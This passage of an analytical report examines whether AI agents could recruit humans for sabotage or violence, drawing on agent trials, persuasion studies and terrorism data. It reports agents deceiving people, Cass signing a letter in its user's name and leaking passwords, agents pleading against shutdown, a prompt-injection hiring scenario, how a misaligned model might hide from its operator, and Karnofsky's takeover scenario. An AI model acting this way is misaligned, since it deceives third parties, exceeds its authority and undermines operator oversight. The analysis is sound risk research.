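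Mona usually gives way on small matters once the staff explain a problem. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby handles the till and the technical side but rarely visits.

Better models and tools do seem to help agents run a business. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money at first, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. With a newer model and proper sales software, the weeks of losses largely disappeared, according to The Next Web. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. Wall Street Journal reporters had talked another of the company's vending agents into giving away its whole stock. An agent this easy to persuade would have trouble managing a recruit like Ashton Evans, who wanted a refund for bad cocaine.

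### Agents that asked strangers for help

Luna and Mona had budgets. In two recent cases, agents had to get something from people who had no obligation to them, and in both cases the agents mentioned the threat of being switched off.

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass, gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and gave it about two weeks. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), drawing on Fry's own video, reports that Cass designed a mug and opened an online shop. Fry says nobody had told it how. Her team then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory if it hadn't sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining its deadline and what would happen if it failed, but it sold nothing.

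Fry's team set both the goal and the penalty, which is left out of the headline version, in which an AI begs for its life. Cass had no reason to doubt the threat it passed on, and a sad story could help an agent told to sell mugs whether or not it cared about being switched off. Cass chose whom to write to and what to tell them, which shows some initiative in looking for help but does not show that it had an aim of its own.

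In an earlier task, the team told Cass to report a pothole. It filed a complaint with the council, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. Nobody had threatened Cass or asked for the letter. Cass was still pursuing its user's goal, but it had brought in another person without checking first.

Cass was also easy to take over. Fry joined a group chat from another phone number as "George", and the team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that he could restore it only if Cass told him everything. Cass gave him its passwords and then posted them on a public website. Anyone who found them could have used Cass's accounts and perhaps written to people in its name.

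Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen emails that the news site Futurism received in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. The agents identified themselves as AI and offered articles, fact-checking or the chance to name a street. One, called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. It said its budget shrank with every action, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic".

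It is unclear what instructions Yun had. iLands calls itself a "user-generated agent network", so a user may have set the $20 target, or the platform's budget rules may have led the agents to look for money. Yun's explanation is weak evidence, because a pitch written to win sympathy would probably sound like this whoever was behind it. Several agents from the platform made similar appeals, so it is more likely that the platform or its users prompted them than that each agent independently decided to ask for money.

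Yun reported that its service had received no orders in 26 days. The Village agents once raised $2,000, but for charity. Asking strangers for money to keep a program running seems to be a poor way to raise funds, at least when the program discloses that it is a program.

### Whether a model would refuse

The people who ran these trials asked agents to handle errands, events and sales. None of them asked an agent to recruit someone to cause harm, so the trials don't show whether a model would refuse.

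Tests of ability may deliberately exclude refusals, as the one by Kinniment and colleagues did. This makes sense for measuring what an agent can do, and it resembles the situation of a malicious user who has found a way around a model's safeguards. But the resulting success rate overstates how often the same model would complete the task for someone who simply asked.

GPT-4's lie and Cass's letter are the closest thing to evidence on this point in these cases. Both agents misled people while doing what their users wanted. This is a reason not to rely on agents to be honest with strangers, but a model that lies to a worker about having bad eyesight might still refuse to hire someone to commit an assault.

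Splitting a task into separate errands makes refusal harder to test. Suppose a user asks an agent to hire someone to photograph a building, and the next week asks it to have a parcel collected nearby. These errands could be parts of a burglary or of a house move. If the agent sees only the errands, and they are identical in both plans, no training will enable it to tell the plans apart. It could refuse all such errands, but then it couldn't help people who are moving house. A fair test would therefore include both plans and count refusing the errands in the harmless plan as a mistake.

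An agent that divides up a harmful task itself doesn't have to spot a pattern across the pieces to refuse. If a user asks it to arrange a burglary, the request states the purpose. A misaligned model with a harmful plan of its own wouldn't have to spot a pattern either, but it would have no reason to refuse, so a good score on refusing users' requests would offer little reassurance about that case.

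### How far the agents got

AI agents have now completed each of the five stages at least in part, always with some human support. None of the agents in these trials was trying to hurt anyone. GPT-4's attempt to get past a CAPTCHA came closest to a harmful aim.

| Stage | What agents did | What people did for them |
|---|---|---|
| Find a person | Luna and Mona advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Told them to run businesses that needed staff |
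| Secure cooperation | GPT-4 offered $20; Village agents attracted volunteers | Supplied GPT-4's money and false name; guaranteed wages at Andon Market |
| Give the task | Luna and Mona instructed staff for months | Corrected or ignored bad instructions |
| Check the result | GPT-4 tested the login; Luna watched by camera | Prompted Luna to deal with the lateness |
| Reward or drop the person | GPT-4 tipped and rated the worker | Carried out the dismissal |

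The agents needed the least help with hiring people and were worst at keeping track of them afterwards. Russia's handlers, by contrast, got photographs of the fires their recruits set, and then often didn't pay them.

The agents' mistakes also did little harm because the people around them knew what the work was for. A barista can see that a café without a stove doesn't need 120 eggs, and a volunteer who finds no clean-up at the address can ask where it is. An unwitting proxy can't catch a bad instruction this way. A courier who doesn't know what a parcel is for will deliver it to the wrong address if that's the one the agent gives.

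## What changes when the handler is an AI system

Human handlers have mostly been thwarted when the police caught their recruits, whereas AI handlers have mostly failed earlier, before the police had a reason to investigate.

| Case | How handlers found people | Why people cooperated | What they knew | How handlers checked results | Why operations failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State planners | Sympathisers contacted them online | Belief | The whole purpose | Recruits' messages and videos | Informants, lack of skill |
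| Russia's saboteurs in Europe | Telegram, friends, brokers | Mostly money | The crime, but often not the client | Photos and video, sometimes a second recruit | Arrests, clumsy work |
| Recruits in the Russia-Ukraine war | Mostly Telegram | Money, threats, false stories | In some cases, not even the real task | Live video, phone location | Police stopped them, or recruits changed the plan |
| Swedish contract violence | Group chats, acquaintances | Money, excitement | The crime, but not the client | Constant messages, a fixer on the spot | Intercepted messages, boasting |
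| RentAHuman | Public listings | Small payments | Only what the listing said | Photos and screenshots | Few applicants got hired |
| Gemini and Gavalas (alleged) | He was already a user | Attachment | That people might die, but not that the story was invented | His own messages and photos | The target didn't exist |
| AI agents in tests | Job sites, social media | Wages, curiosity | Mostly what the work was for | Cameras, a test login | Invented facts, forgotten tasks |

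### What software adds and what it lacks

An AI handler's clearest advantage is in finding people. It can hold many conversations at once, in whatever language each person speaks, without tiring. Recruiters have already automated some first contact. Privet Bot greeted people with menus, and in August 2025 a video in the name of Russian military intelligence sent viewers to an automated program on Telegram, according to RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign*. Novinky's *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* reports a Russian claim that Ukrainian intelligence recruited young Russians through a dating chatbot. This is one side's allegation, and the recruiters could still have been human, since a dating bot may only match people with each other.

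An AI handler needs accounts that online platforms haven't banned, and it needs people to reply to its messages. Many of the Islamic State's recruits were already looking for the group when they found a planner. An AI system that isn't acting for a known group would have to approach strangers or pretend to belong to a group that potential recruits admire.

Giving instructions also looks fairly easy to automate. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point noticed that different Islamic State planners gave their American contacts very similar instructions, almost as if they were using a common script.

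Romance-baiting scammers use scripts. They befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where much of this work takes place. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found victims and won their trust. Managers then took over to get the money.

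A language model could do most of that 87%, and some scam compounds already use one. But a scam victim only has to send money, while a human proxy has to go to the right place and do the right thing there. The agents in the AI Village sent volunteers to the wrong park, and Luna forgot its own attendance policy.

Software helps least with checking the result, because the evidence still has to come from someone at the scene. An AI handler could compare a photo with maps or other people's reports faster than a human could, but a proxy who wants the money without doing the job can also use AI to fake the photo. The handler could hire a second person to check on the first, as the Russian network in Lithuania did.

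An AI handler can easily pay people if it has money and an account to send it from. In tests, agents mostly got both from the people running the test, and they were bad at earning more money. Even with money, the handler can't make anyone obey, as the recruit in Kamianets-Podilskyi showed when he sent his bomb by parcel.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI systems can change people's political opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their answers with factual claims. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe another experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, in which likely Trump voters moved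 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that people were using for other things. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

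The secret arguments moved that group's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. A single open conversation about basic income moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points.

This was partly because basic income rarely came up. Forty percent of the users with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so the arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them.

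This is only partly reassuring. The chatbot had to avoid suspicion, whereas a handler who wants something done eventually has to ask for it. An average can also hide a large change in a few people, and a handler with a big enough audience might need only one of them. If the chatbot had moved one user in a thousand by three standard deviations, the average would have risen by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for the experiment to detect.

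### Why an opinion is weaker evidence than an act

People can change their minds without acting differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both opinions and actions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and e-mail address. These people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something unrelated. In the second experiment, the difference was 19.7 points.

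The approaches that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a study of opinions to predict what people will do.

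Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The Islamic State's planners also got most of their results from people who were already sympathetic. A persuasive AI may therefore be better at getting supporters to act than at winning over opponents, at least when the act is as easy as signing a petition.

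Google DeepMind researchers found a similar gap when some money was at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, and the others read one-sided information cards.

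On policy, Gemini changed more people's views than the cards did and got more of them to agree to sign a petition, but it didn't detectably increase donations. On investments, it got more people to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. On supplements, Gemini flipped more people's preferences when explicitly told to manipulate them, but it didn't get detectably more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial or to consult an adviser.

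Manipulation didn't reliably make Gemini more effective either. In the policy conversations, when the researchers told it to use cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the results of the two versions didn't differ significantly.

The experiment most like a handler's work is also the smallest. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The participants believed both were human. Each partner later asked them to install an app. About ten people (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. An AI can evidently build trust over several days and then use it, but with so few participants, the size of the gap is unreliable.

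None of these acts could have put a participant in prison or hospital. Someone who has agreed to burn down a warehouse has time to think about the risk on the way there, and friends may talk him out of it. The participants were also paid to take part, and they could expect researchers not to ask for anything terrible. No ethics board would approve an experiment that removed these differences.

The experiments are more relevant to unwitting proxies, who think they are agreeing to a small favour. An AI handler only needs to give them a believable reason for the errand, and the experiments suggest that AI can already get many people to do small things.

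### A misaligned model has to hide from its operator

A human handler hides from the police but usually has the support of an employer or group. A misaligned model would also have to hide from its own operator, the user or company that runs it. The operator typically owns the model's accounts, pays its bills and can read its messages, so it could discover what the model was doing.

Every stage is harder if the model has to hide what it is doing from its operator. A payment to a proxy shows up on the operator's bank statement, and a confused proxy may write to the company that the model claims to represent. People often corrected the mistakes that Luna and the Village agents made, but a model can't ask for help with something it is hiding. Secrecy also gets harder over time, since an operator might miss a single errand but would probably notice if the errands went on for years.

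An AI agent could hide an errand more easily if its operator already used it to manage people. An agent that runs a shop, for example, sends its staff instructions all day, and one more would hardly stand out. The staff would also have a real employer and a real wage, so the agent wouldn't need to invent a reason for them to trust it.

A copy of the model running on computers that its developer doesn't control would have no operator to hide from, but it would have to get its own money and accounts and keep paying for the computers. These are inferences from how companies run AI agents today, since nobody has yet caught a misaligned model recruiting a proxy.

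### A hijacked model works with borrowed accounts

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon. One travel page it reads contains a line, invisible to human visitors, saying that the plan requires a new photo of a certain fountain and that the agent should hire someone to take it. The model receives the user's request and the travel page as one long text. It should treat the page only as information, but it can't always tell information from instructions.

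If the model mistakes a line requesting a photo for part of its job, and has access to a hiring marketplace and a way to pay, it posts a listing for the photo. Someone in Lisbon takes the picture and is paid with the user's money. The user may not find out until the charge appears.

The hijacker's main advantage is access to the user's account. It may come with money, a payment history and an honest customer's name, all of which a misaligned model would struggle to get without its operator noticing. But the hijacker's plan fails if the model ignores the planted instruction, cannot hire people or must ask the user before it pays.

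Even if the job goes ahead, the photo goes to the user's account. Unless the hijacker can see that account, he can't check the result or answer the worker's questions. He may also have little time, because the user can end the session at any moment. Hijacking therefore seems better suited to one simple errand than to a long relationship with a proxy, like the one between the London arsonists and their handlers.

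*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* points out that a worker's profile or the proof of a finished job could contain hidden instructions, just as a travel page could. In principle, a worker could therefore hijack the agent that hired them.

The text may not need to contain an instruction. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that persuasive text unrelated to an agent's task could still influence how the agent carried it out, although the final output looked normal. The experiments weren't about hiring people, and changing how an agent works is much easier than getting it to run a particular errand. But the results suggest that a user who looks only at the finished work could miss an outsider's influence.

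### A malicious user can correct the mistakes

A malicious user supplies the intent, so the AI doesn't need an aim of its own. The user may also have money, accounts and some knowledge of the area. They can correct the AI's mistakes, such as sending a proxy to the wrong address, and complete any stage where it gets stuck.

The scam compounds already work roughly like this, with AI helping with the conversations while managers handle the money. A violent gang could similarly let a model answer the hundreds of people who respond to an advertisement, and have a member take over once someone seems serious.

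Extremists have also used chatbots before attacks. The New Republic reports that the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research group, has documented at least five such cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. In these cases the extremists consulted a chatbot about their own attacks, which is a step short of having an AI system direct someone else.

The model might refuse to help, but only if it can tell that the request is harmful. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because befriending someone looks harmless. A user who openly asks for an attack should be easier to stop. The user also risks prison, which gives him a reason for caution that a model doesn't have.

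Misuse still looks like the most immediate of the three threats. Criminals are already using AI for similar work, and misuse doesn't require an outsider to take control of the model or the model to hide information from its operator.

### Could AI agents take over extremist recruitment?

*When AI Agents Recruit*, by Kenneth Yeo Yaoren of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues that AI agents could do much of an extremist recruiter's work. These "agentic proselytisers", as Yeo calls them, would pick out vulnerable people, contact them through invented personas and keep up a personal conversation with each one.

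Human recruiters already do this, but slowly. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of the Islamic State, built a following in 2015 and 2016 by talking informally to sympathisers on Facebook and Telegram. Yeo thinks AI agents could take over this routine work and leave the recruiter free to plan.

He doesn't claim that this has happened, and he finds no evidence that any group has organised the use of chatbots to radicalise people. Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots, but he thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs the teenagers already had. He takes the same view of Jaswant Singh Chail's case.

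According to Yeo, AI is already persuasive enough to win converts, but an AI agent seeking them would also have to make credible first contact, using social media accounts it created and ran itself. He therefore wants governments and companies to stop AI agents from contacting people first, even for harmless purposes.

Such a ban would make it harder to contact strangers in large numbers. But it wouldn't have protected Yazdani, Lutchman, Earl or Gavalas, who all made the first contact themselves. It would also stop the AI Village's agents from writing to venues, which is a real drawback if agents are to do ordinary office work.

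The main objection to Yeo's argument is that past cases depended only partly on online conversation. ICCT reports that friends were crucial in recruiting young saboteurs for Russia. Ukrainian refugees from areas that Russia now occupies often heard from someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and was working for Russian military intelligence. An AI system could pretend to be that person, but it would have to know a good deal about both the person and the refugee.

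Recruiters also had trouble knowing whom to trust. *The recruiter's dilemma*, by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, describes recruitment as a game in which the recruiter looks for signs of loyalty that an informant would find hard to fake. In Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s, al-Qaeda's recruiters preferred war veterans and were reluctant to recruit online. Hegghammer's *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums* found that distrust was high and direct recruitment rare on Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011.

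The Islamic State's planners later recruited online anyway, and the presence of informants in their plots suggests that the earlier caution was sensible. A malicious user could take a chance on more doubtful recruits by having an AI agent talk to them, because the agent can't be arrested and may not know who the user is. A misaligned model would have more to lose, since an informant's report could lead its developer to switch it off.

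Attack records also support the objection. *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid, 2022) covers 439 people behind completed and foiled jihadist attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 54% had radicalised mostly offline and 18% mostly online. The offline group completed their attacks more often than the online group (29% compared with 12%). Only 2% had radicalised through online propaganda without any known social contact. A UK government study of convicted extremists in England and Wales likewise found that attackers who had radicalised mainly online were the least successful.

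These figures don't prove that offline contact caused the difference. The attackers in Hamid's data with the highest completion rate, 60%, had radicalised offline and acted alone, and 74% of them had a criminal record or had been in prison. Their experience with crime may have mattered as much as their friends did.

Hamid's figures also complicate the argument about local groups, because people who attacked in groups had a completion rate of only 15%. *Online Radicalisation*, a study of 231 Islamic State terrorists, found that those with strong networks both online and offline had mostly plotted as part of a group. Friends may therefore make people more willing to attack without making the attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because each extra member might reveal the plot.

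AI might also imitate some of what a group provides. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on AI and radicalisation, lists integration into a group as one of four stages where AI could play a part. Milan Obaidi, one of its authors, told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that AI "does not create radicalisation out of the blue" but can amplify known psychological mechanisms in people already at risk.

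A single AI system could run ten accounts, each posing as a different new friend of a recruit, and use them to encourage him at any hour. But it could not meet him in person or bring him a weapon.

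## How many people an AI system could direct, and to what effect

An AI system could write to far more people than any human recruiter, but most of them wouldn't do anything for it, and some of those who tried would fail. A simple estimate of the harm starts with the number of people contacted and multiplies it by four shares:

completed acts = people contacted × share who agree × share of those who act × share of those whom nobody stops × share of those whose act works

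Agreeing means saying yes to the task, and acting means setting out to do it. Police, informants or worried relatives may then intervene. An act works if it has the effect the handler wanted, so a fire that burns out in a minute doesn't count as one that worked.

### What is known about each term

Only the handler knows how many people he has contacted. Outsiders have made a few guesses. Indian officials, for example, believed that one Islamic State planner was in touch with more than 800 Indians.

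The best data on the share of people who agree come from RentAHuman, where 5.3% of views led to an application. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the rate was nearly as high for listings posted through software (4.8%) as for those posted on the website (5.5%). Hirers filled only 0.8% of the places, so the site had no shortage of willing workers. But one worker may view fifty listings, so these rates don't measure the share of workers who would apply. Most of the jobs were also harmless. The share who would agree to arson is surely much lower, and nobody has measured it.

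Even less is known about how many people act after agreeing, because a recruit who quietly changes his mind leaves no record. A handler can influence whether a recruit goes through with it. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes a German case. In July 2016 Mohammed Daleel took a bomb to a music festival, saw checks at the entrance and began to waver. An Islamic State planner who was messaging him told him to go to a restaurant instead. Daleel set the bomb off by a wine bar, killing himself and wounding 15 people. An AI handler would always be available at such a moment, though Daleel had already taken a bomb to the festival before he needed the push.

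There is more evidence on how often the authorities intervene. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 82% of jihadist plots in the United States were at least partly foiled. Most of the foiled plots involved surveillance or informants who infiltrated the plot early.

The last share is hard to measure because sources define success differently. *110 Sabotage Acts in Three Years*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, counts every Russian operation that wasn't foiled as a success.

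### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI handler writes to 10,000 people, and 1% of them (100) agree. A fifth of those (20) act. The police stop half of them, and half of the remaining ten succeed. The handler gets five successful acts, or one for every 2,000 people contacted.

The number of contacts is the easiest term for an AI system to increase. If it wrote to a million people and the shares stayed the same, it would get 500 acts.

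The shares probably wouldn't stay the same, because a sensible handler starts with the most likely recruits, such as members of a sympathetic chat group, and then has to move on to people who are less interested. If only 1,000 of the million would ever agree, the agreeing share is 0.1%, and a hundred times as many contacts produce only ten times as many acts, 50 instead of five. Writing to another million people with no interest would produce no more acts.

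A handler who uses unwitting proxies runs out of willing people much later, because more people will deliver a parcel than plant a bomb.

### When one discovery exposes many recruits

The example so far treats each recruit as a separate case. In practice, recruits may share an account, a source of payment or a style of message, so investigators who find one recruit can then find the others.

The more recruits Junaid Hussain had, the more the authorities gained by watching him. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list nine cases he was involved in between May and August 2015, from Massachusetts to Melbourne. A single Twitter message between him and a sympathiser could be enough to bring that person to the authorities' attention. WaterISAC's *Dip in Islamic State Attacks in the West*, a bulletin from a security network for water utilities, reports that police also downloaded contacts and chats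 from seized phones, so one arrest could lead them to a whole network.

Software also leaves records that can trace tasks to a common source. One RentAHuman account posted 20 listings under three names, but the site's identifier still linked them. Checking the work creates more records. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the task listings in his sample asked for photos and 31% for proof of identity. A shared writing style is weaker evidence of a common source, because a popular model writes in much the same way for millions of innocent users.

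To add linked discovery to the example, suppose that one arrest in ten reveals the link and the police then stop everyone who hasn't yet acted. A hundred recruits lead to ten arrests, so each recruit has a 1% chance of exposing the rest. Each also has a 5% chance of completing an act if nobody else exposes the network.

If *n* recruits act one after another, the handler can expect 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) completed acts. If they must all wait for the same day, and the arrests come during the preparations, the expected number is 0.05 × *n* × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

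| People contacted | People who agree | Completed acts, no links | Linked, one after another | Linked, all on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.002 |

When linked recruits act one after another, the expected number of completed acts never exceeds five, which is each recruit's 5% chance of completing an act divided by the 1% chance of exposing the network. A handler with 300 recruits already reaches about 95% of that limit, so contacting more people adds little. When everyone has to wait for the same day, the expected number is highest with about 100 recruits. Beyond that, each extra recruit lowers it because the added risk of exposure outweighs the added chance of a completed act.

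The police are often slower than the example assumes. ICCT describes a group in Latvia that allegedly carried out an arson attack for Russia in autumn 2023, but the authorities detained three of the four suspects only in spring 2025. If another 100 recruits had their turn before the police used the link, the handler could expect about five more acts. The limit applies separately to each set of linked recruits, so the total would be higher for a handler whose recruits had less in common. But sharing accounts and reusing messages helps a handler run many recruits at once with little effort.

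### Checking the example against history

ICCT's dataset has 151 Russian incidents in four years. If the 81% completion rate from its first version still holds, recruits carried out about 120 of them. Without links, the worked example produces one completed act per 1,000 contacts, so 120 acts would take 120,000 contacts. That is plausible, given that one channel advertising Privet Bot had about 550,000 subscribers.

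This is a weak check, because many other combinations of shares would fit equally well, but it does count against very high estimates. If one in a hundred people who saw such an advertisement had committed sabotage, that channel alone would have produced 5,500 saboteurs.

The Islamic State's record is harder to use. Dass found that 89% of known online-directed plots failed, but the other 11% matches neither the formula's share of people whom nobody stops nor its last three shares combined. A known plot may begin at any point between agreeing and acting, and it may fail through an arrest, a faulty bomb or a loss of nerve. Using 11% as the share whom nobody stops would cut the example's result from five acts to about one, while using it in place of the last three shares would raise the result to 11.

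Known plots are also a biased sample. Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, argues that counting only launched attacks may misrepresent the threat, so his dataset also includes foiled plots. Including them gives a much better denominator, but it still leaves out recruits who dropped out unnoticed. Informants can also distort the rate. If an informant keeps a hesitant recruit involved until the arrest, the case counts as a failed plot, even though the recruit might never have acted alone.

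The rate can also change over time. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones describe how violent groups first fail with a new technology, then improve as it does and achieve a breakthrough, and governments and companies then respond. They see Hussain's many arrested recruits as part of the learning stage. By July 2016, when Daleel and another man attacked in Germany within a week of each other, the planners were using encrypted messages throughout, and the authorities had no warning.

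This is a good reason not to treat early failures as permanent, including those of AI agents that send volunteers to the wrong park. But neither German attack killed any of its victims, and Dass's 89% covers the years up to 2020, including the supposed breakthrough, so any improvement in online planning was modest or brief.

More recent plots by minors in Europe have also failed at a high rate. Erik Hacker (CTC Sentinel, 2025) thinks this is partly because the teenagers left extensive digital traces and had weak or no ties to terrorist groups and online coaches. An AI system could provide the missing coaching, but the conversations would leave another digital trace.

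### Disruption, a skilled act and lasting control

Whether a given number of recruits is enough depends on the purpose. Scattered disruption requires the least of recruits. The handler needs a steady supply of people who can each do something simple, and individual failures matter little. The discovery of one recruit can lead police to others, which limits the total, but it doesn't undo what the recruits have already done. Human handlers have clearly achieved scattered disruption in Europe and Ukraine. No AI system is known to have done so, although finding and instructing people for simple errands is the part of the work that AI agents already do best.

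A single act that needs a few skilled people is much harder. Suppose one in 50 of the people who agree has the right skill. The 10,000 contacts in the worked example then produce two suitable people, who may live on different continents. If the act needs three, and each has the example's 5% chance of completing their part, all three will succeed about once in 8,000 tries. Careful selection and training would improve these odds, but both take time and contact.

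The Sydney bomb plot of 2017 shows how close a remotely guided group can get to carrying out an attack. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Operation Silves*, the plot went unnoticed for more than six months, until a foreign intelligence partner warned Australian authorities on 26 July. They arrested four suspects three days later. The Islamic State supplied bomb parts, and the plotters had a brother in Syria whom they trusted. An AI handler without these advantages would need another supplier and another way to gain recruits' trust.

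Russia also seems to rely on people it already knows for harder jobs. ICCT reports that one of the saboteurs behind the 2025 railway explosion in Poland had a longer-standing relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier attack on a factory in Ukraine.

The best evidence that online instructions can replace some skill comes from Ukraine, where teenagers built bombs that worked. But their handlers could tolerate many failures, so the evidence covers crude bombs and near misses, not an operation in which several remotely recruited experts all had to do their jobs correctly.

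Lasting physical control would require a large workforce that stays for years, keeps power and equipment running, and remains loyal when the authorities arrive. The nearest precedent is the Islamic State. In late 2014 its supporters ran more than 46,000 Twitter accounts, averaging about 1,000 followers each. Nearly 42,000 foreigners from over 120 countries joined militant groups in Iraq and Syria, and Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors attribute this partly to the Islamic State's online communications.

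So online messages can help to raise an army. But these recruits travelled to a place where commanders could train, feed and punish them in person. No handler working only through messages has achieved anything similar, and even this group lost most of its territory within a few years.

### Could human helpers support an AI takeover?

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the fullest argument that they could. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is how he gets several hundred million copies working for a year.

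In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies would obtain property for the AIs, which he calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs would use it to make money, build equipment and recruit more allies. Most AIs elsewhere would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as most people avoid hopeless attacks on their government before a revolution. By the time the danger became clear, the headquarters might be strong enough that governments hesitated to attack it.

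Karnofsky thinks the AIs could do some things without people. They could rent servers by posing as ordinary customers, or hide on the servers of the company that runs them. He also considers a world with very few AIs, where one hacks into enough servers to copy itself and then recruits a few allies. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade on the stock market.

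Sceptics reply that AIs would still depend on people to maintain their servers and power, at least until robots could do that work (*one does not simply replace the humans*). Recruiting more people would make the AIs easier to notice, and humans could then switch them off.

The two sides make different assumptions:

| | Human allies make a takeover possible | Dependence on people prevents it |
|---|---|---|
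| Capability | AIs match skilled remote workers and coordinate in huge numbers | AIs can't yet replace the people who maintain power and computers |
| Time | AIs can wait and build up resources unnoticed | Someone exposes them before they become independent |
| Response of states | Slow to notice, then reluctant to attack | Quick to shut down the servers once they know |

Whether a plan stays hidden depends heavily on how likely each helper is to expose it. If the chance is 1% a year, a headquarters with 20 helpers has a 37% chance of staying hidden for five years. With 200 helpers the chance is about 0.004%, which strongly favours the sceptics. But people who believe they work for an ordinary company have little to report. If each has only a 0.01% chance of exposing the plan in a year, a headquarters with 200 of them would stay hidden for five years about 90% of the time. These rates are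 also invented, but they show why the two sides can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

Unwitting helpers make it easiest for the AIs to avoid detection, but they have no reason to stay once the police arrive. To survive discovery, the AIs need helpers who know what they are part of and remain loyal. Karnofsky's scenario requires the AIs both to stay hidden and to survive being discovered, and nobody has shown that an AI system could gather many people who would knowingly stay loyal to it.

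The sceptics may also be too confident in a quick shutdown. European governments have known about Russia's sabotage campaign for years without ending it, largely because the handlers are in Russia. If a government protected an AI headquarters, other governments might be equally unable to reach it. The sceptics' argument also gets weaker as machines take over maintaining power supplies and computers.

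An AI system might also prevent a shutdown by influencing the few people who could order one. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) examines this possibility, and Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies. The paper reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, without being prompted to, set up fake online identities and tried to persuade real people to add malicious code to open-source software. This shows that a model may try to get people to act for it without being asked, though adding code isn't a physical act and the attempt falls far short of controlling a government or running a headquarters.

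## Warning signs and what monitoring has achieved

How soon a plan is discovered depends on who can notice it, and each observer sees a different part of the handler's work.

| Observer | Possible signal | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A user planning violence, or an agent hiring people unasked | Models it doesn't host, events outside the chat | An innocent user loses an account or gets a police visit |
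| Messaging service | Public advertisements, complaints from users | Encrypted conversations | Lawful groups disappear |
| Job platform | One account posting errands that fit together | Errands posted elsewhere, lies about their purpose | Workers lose honest jobs |
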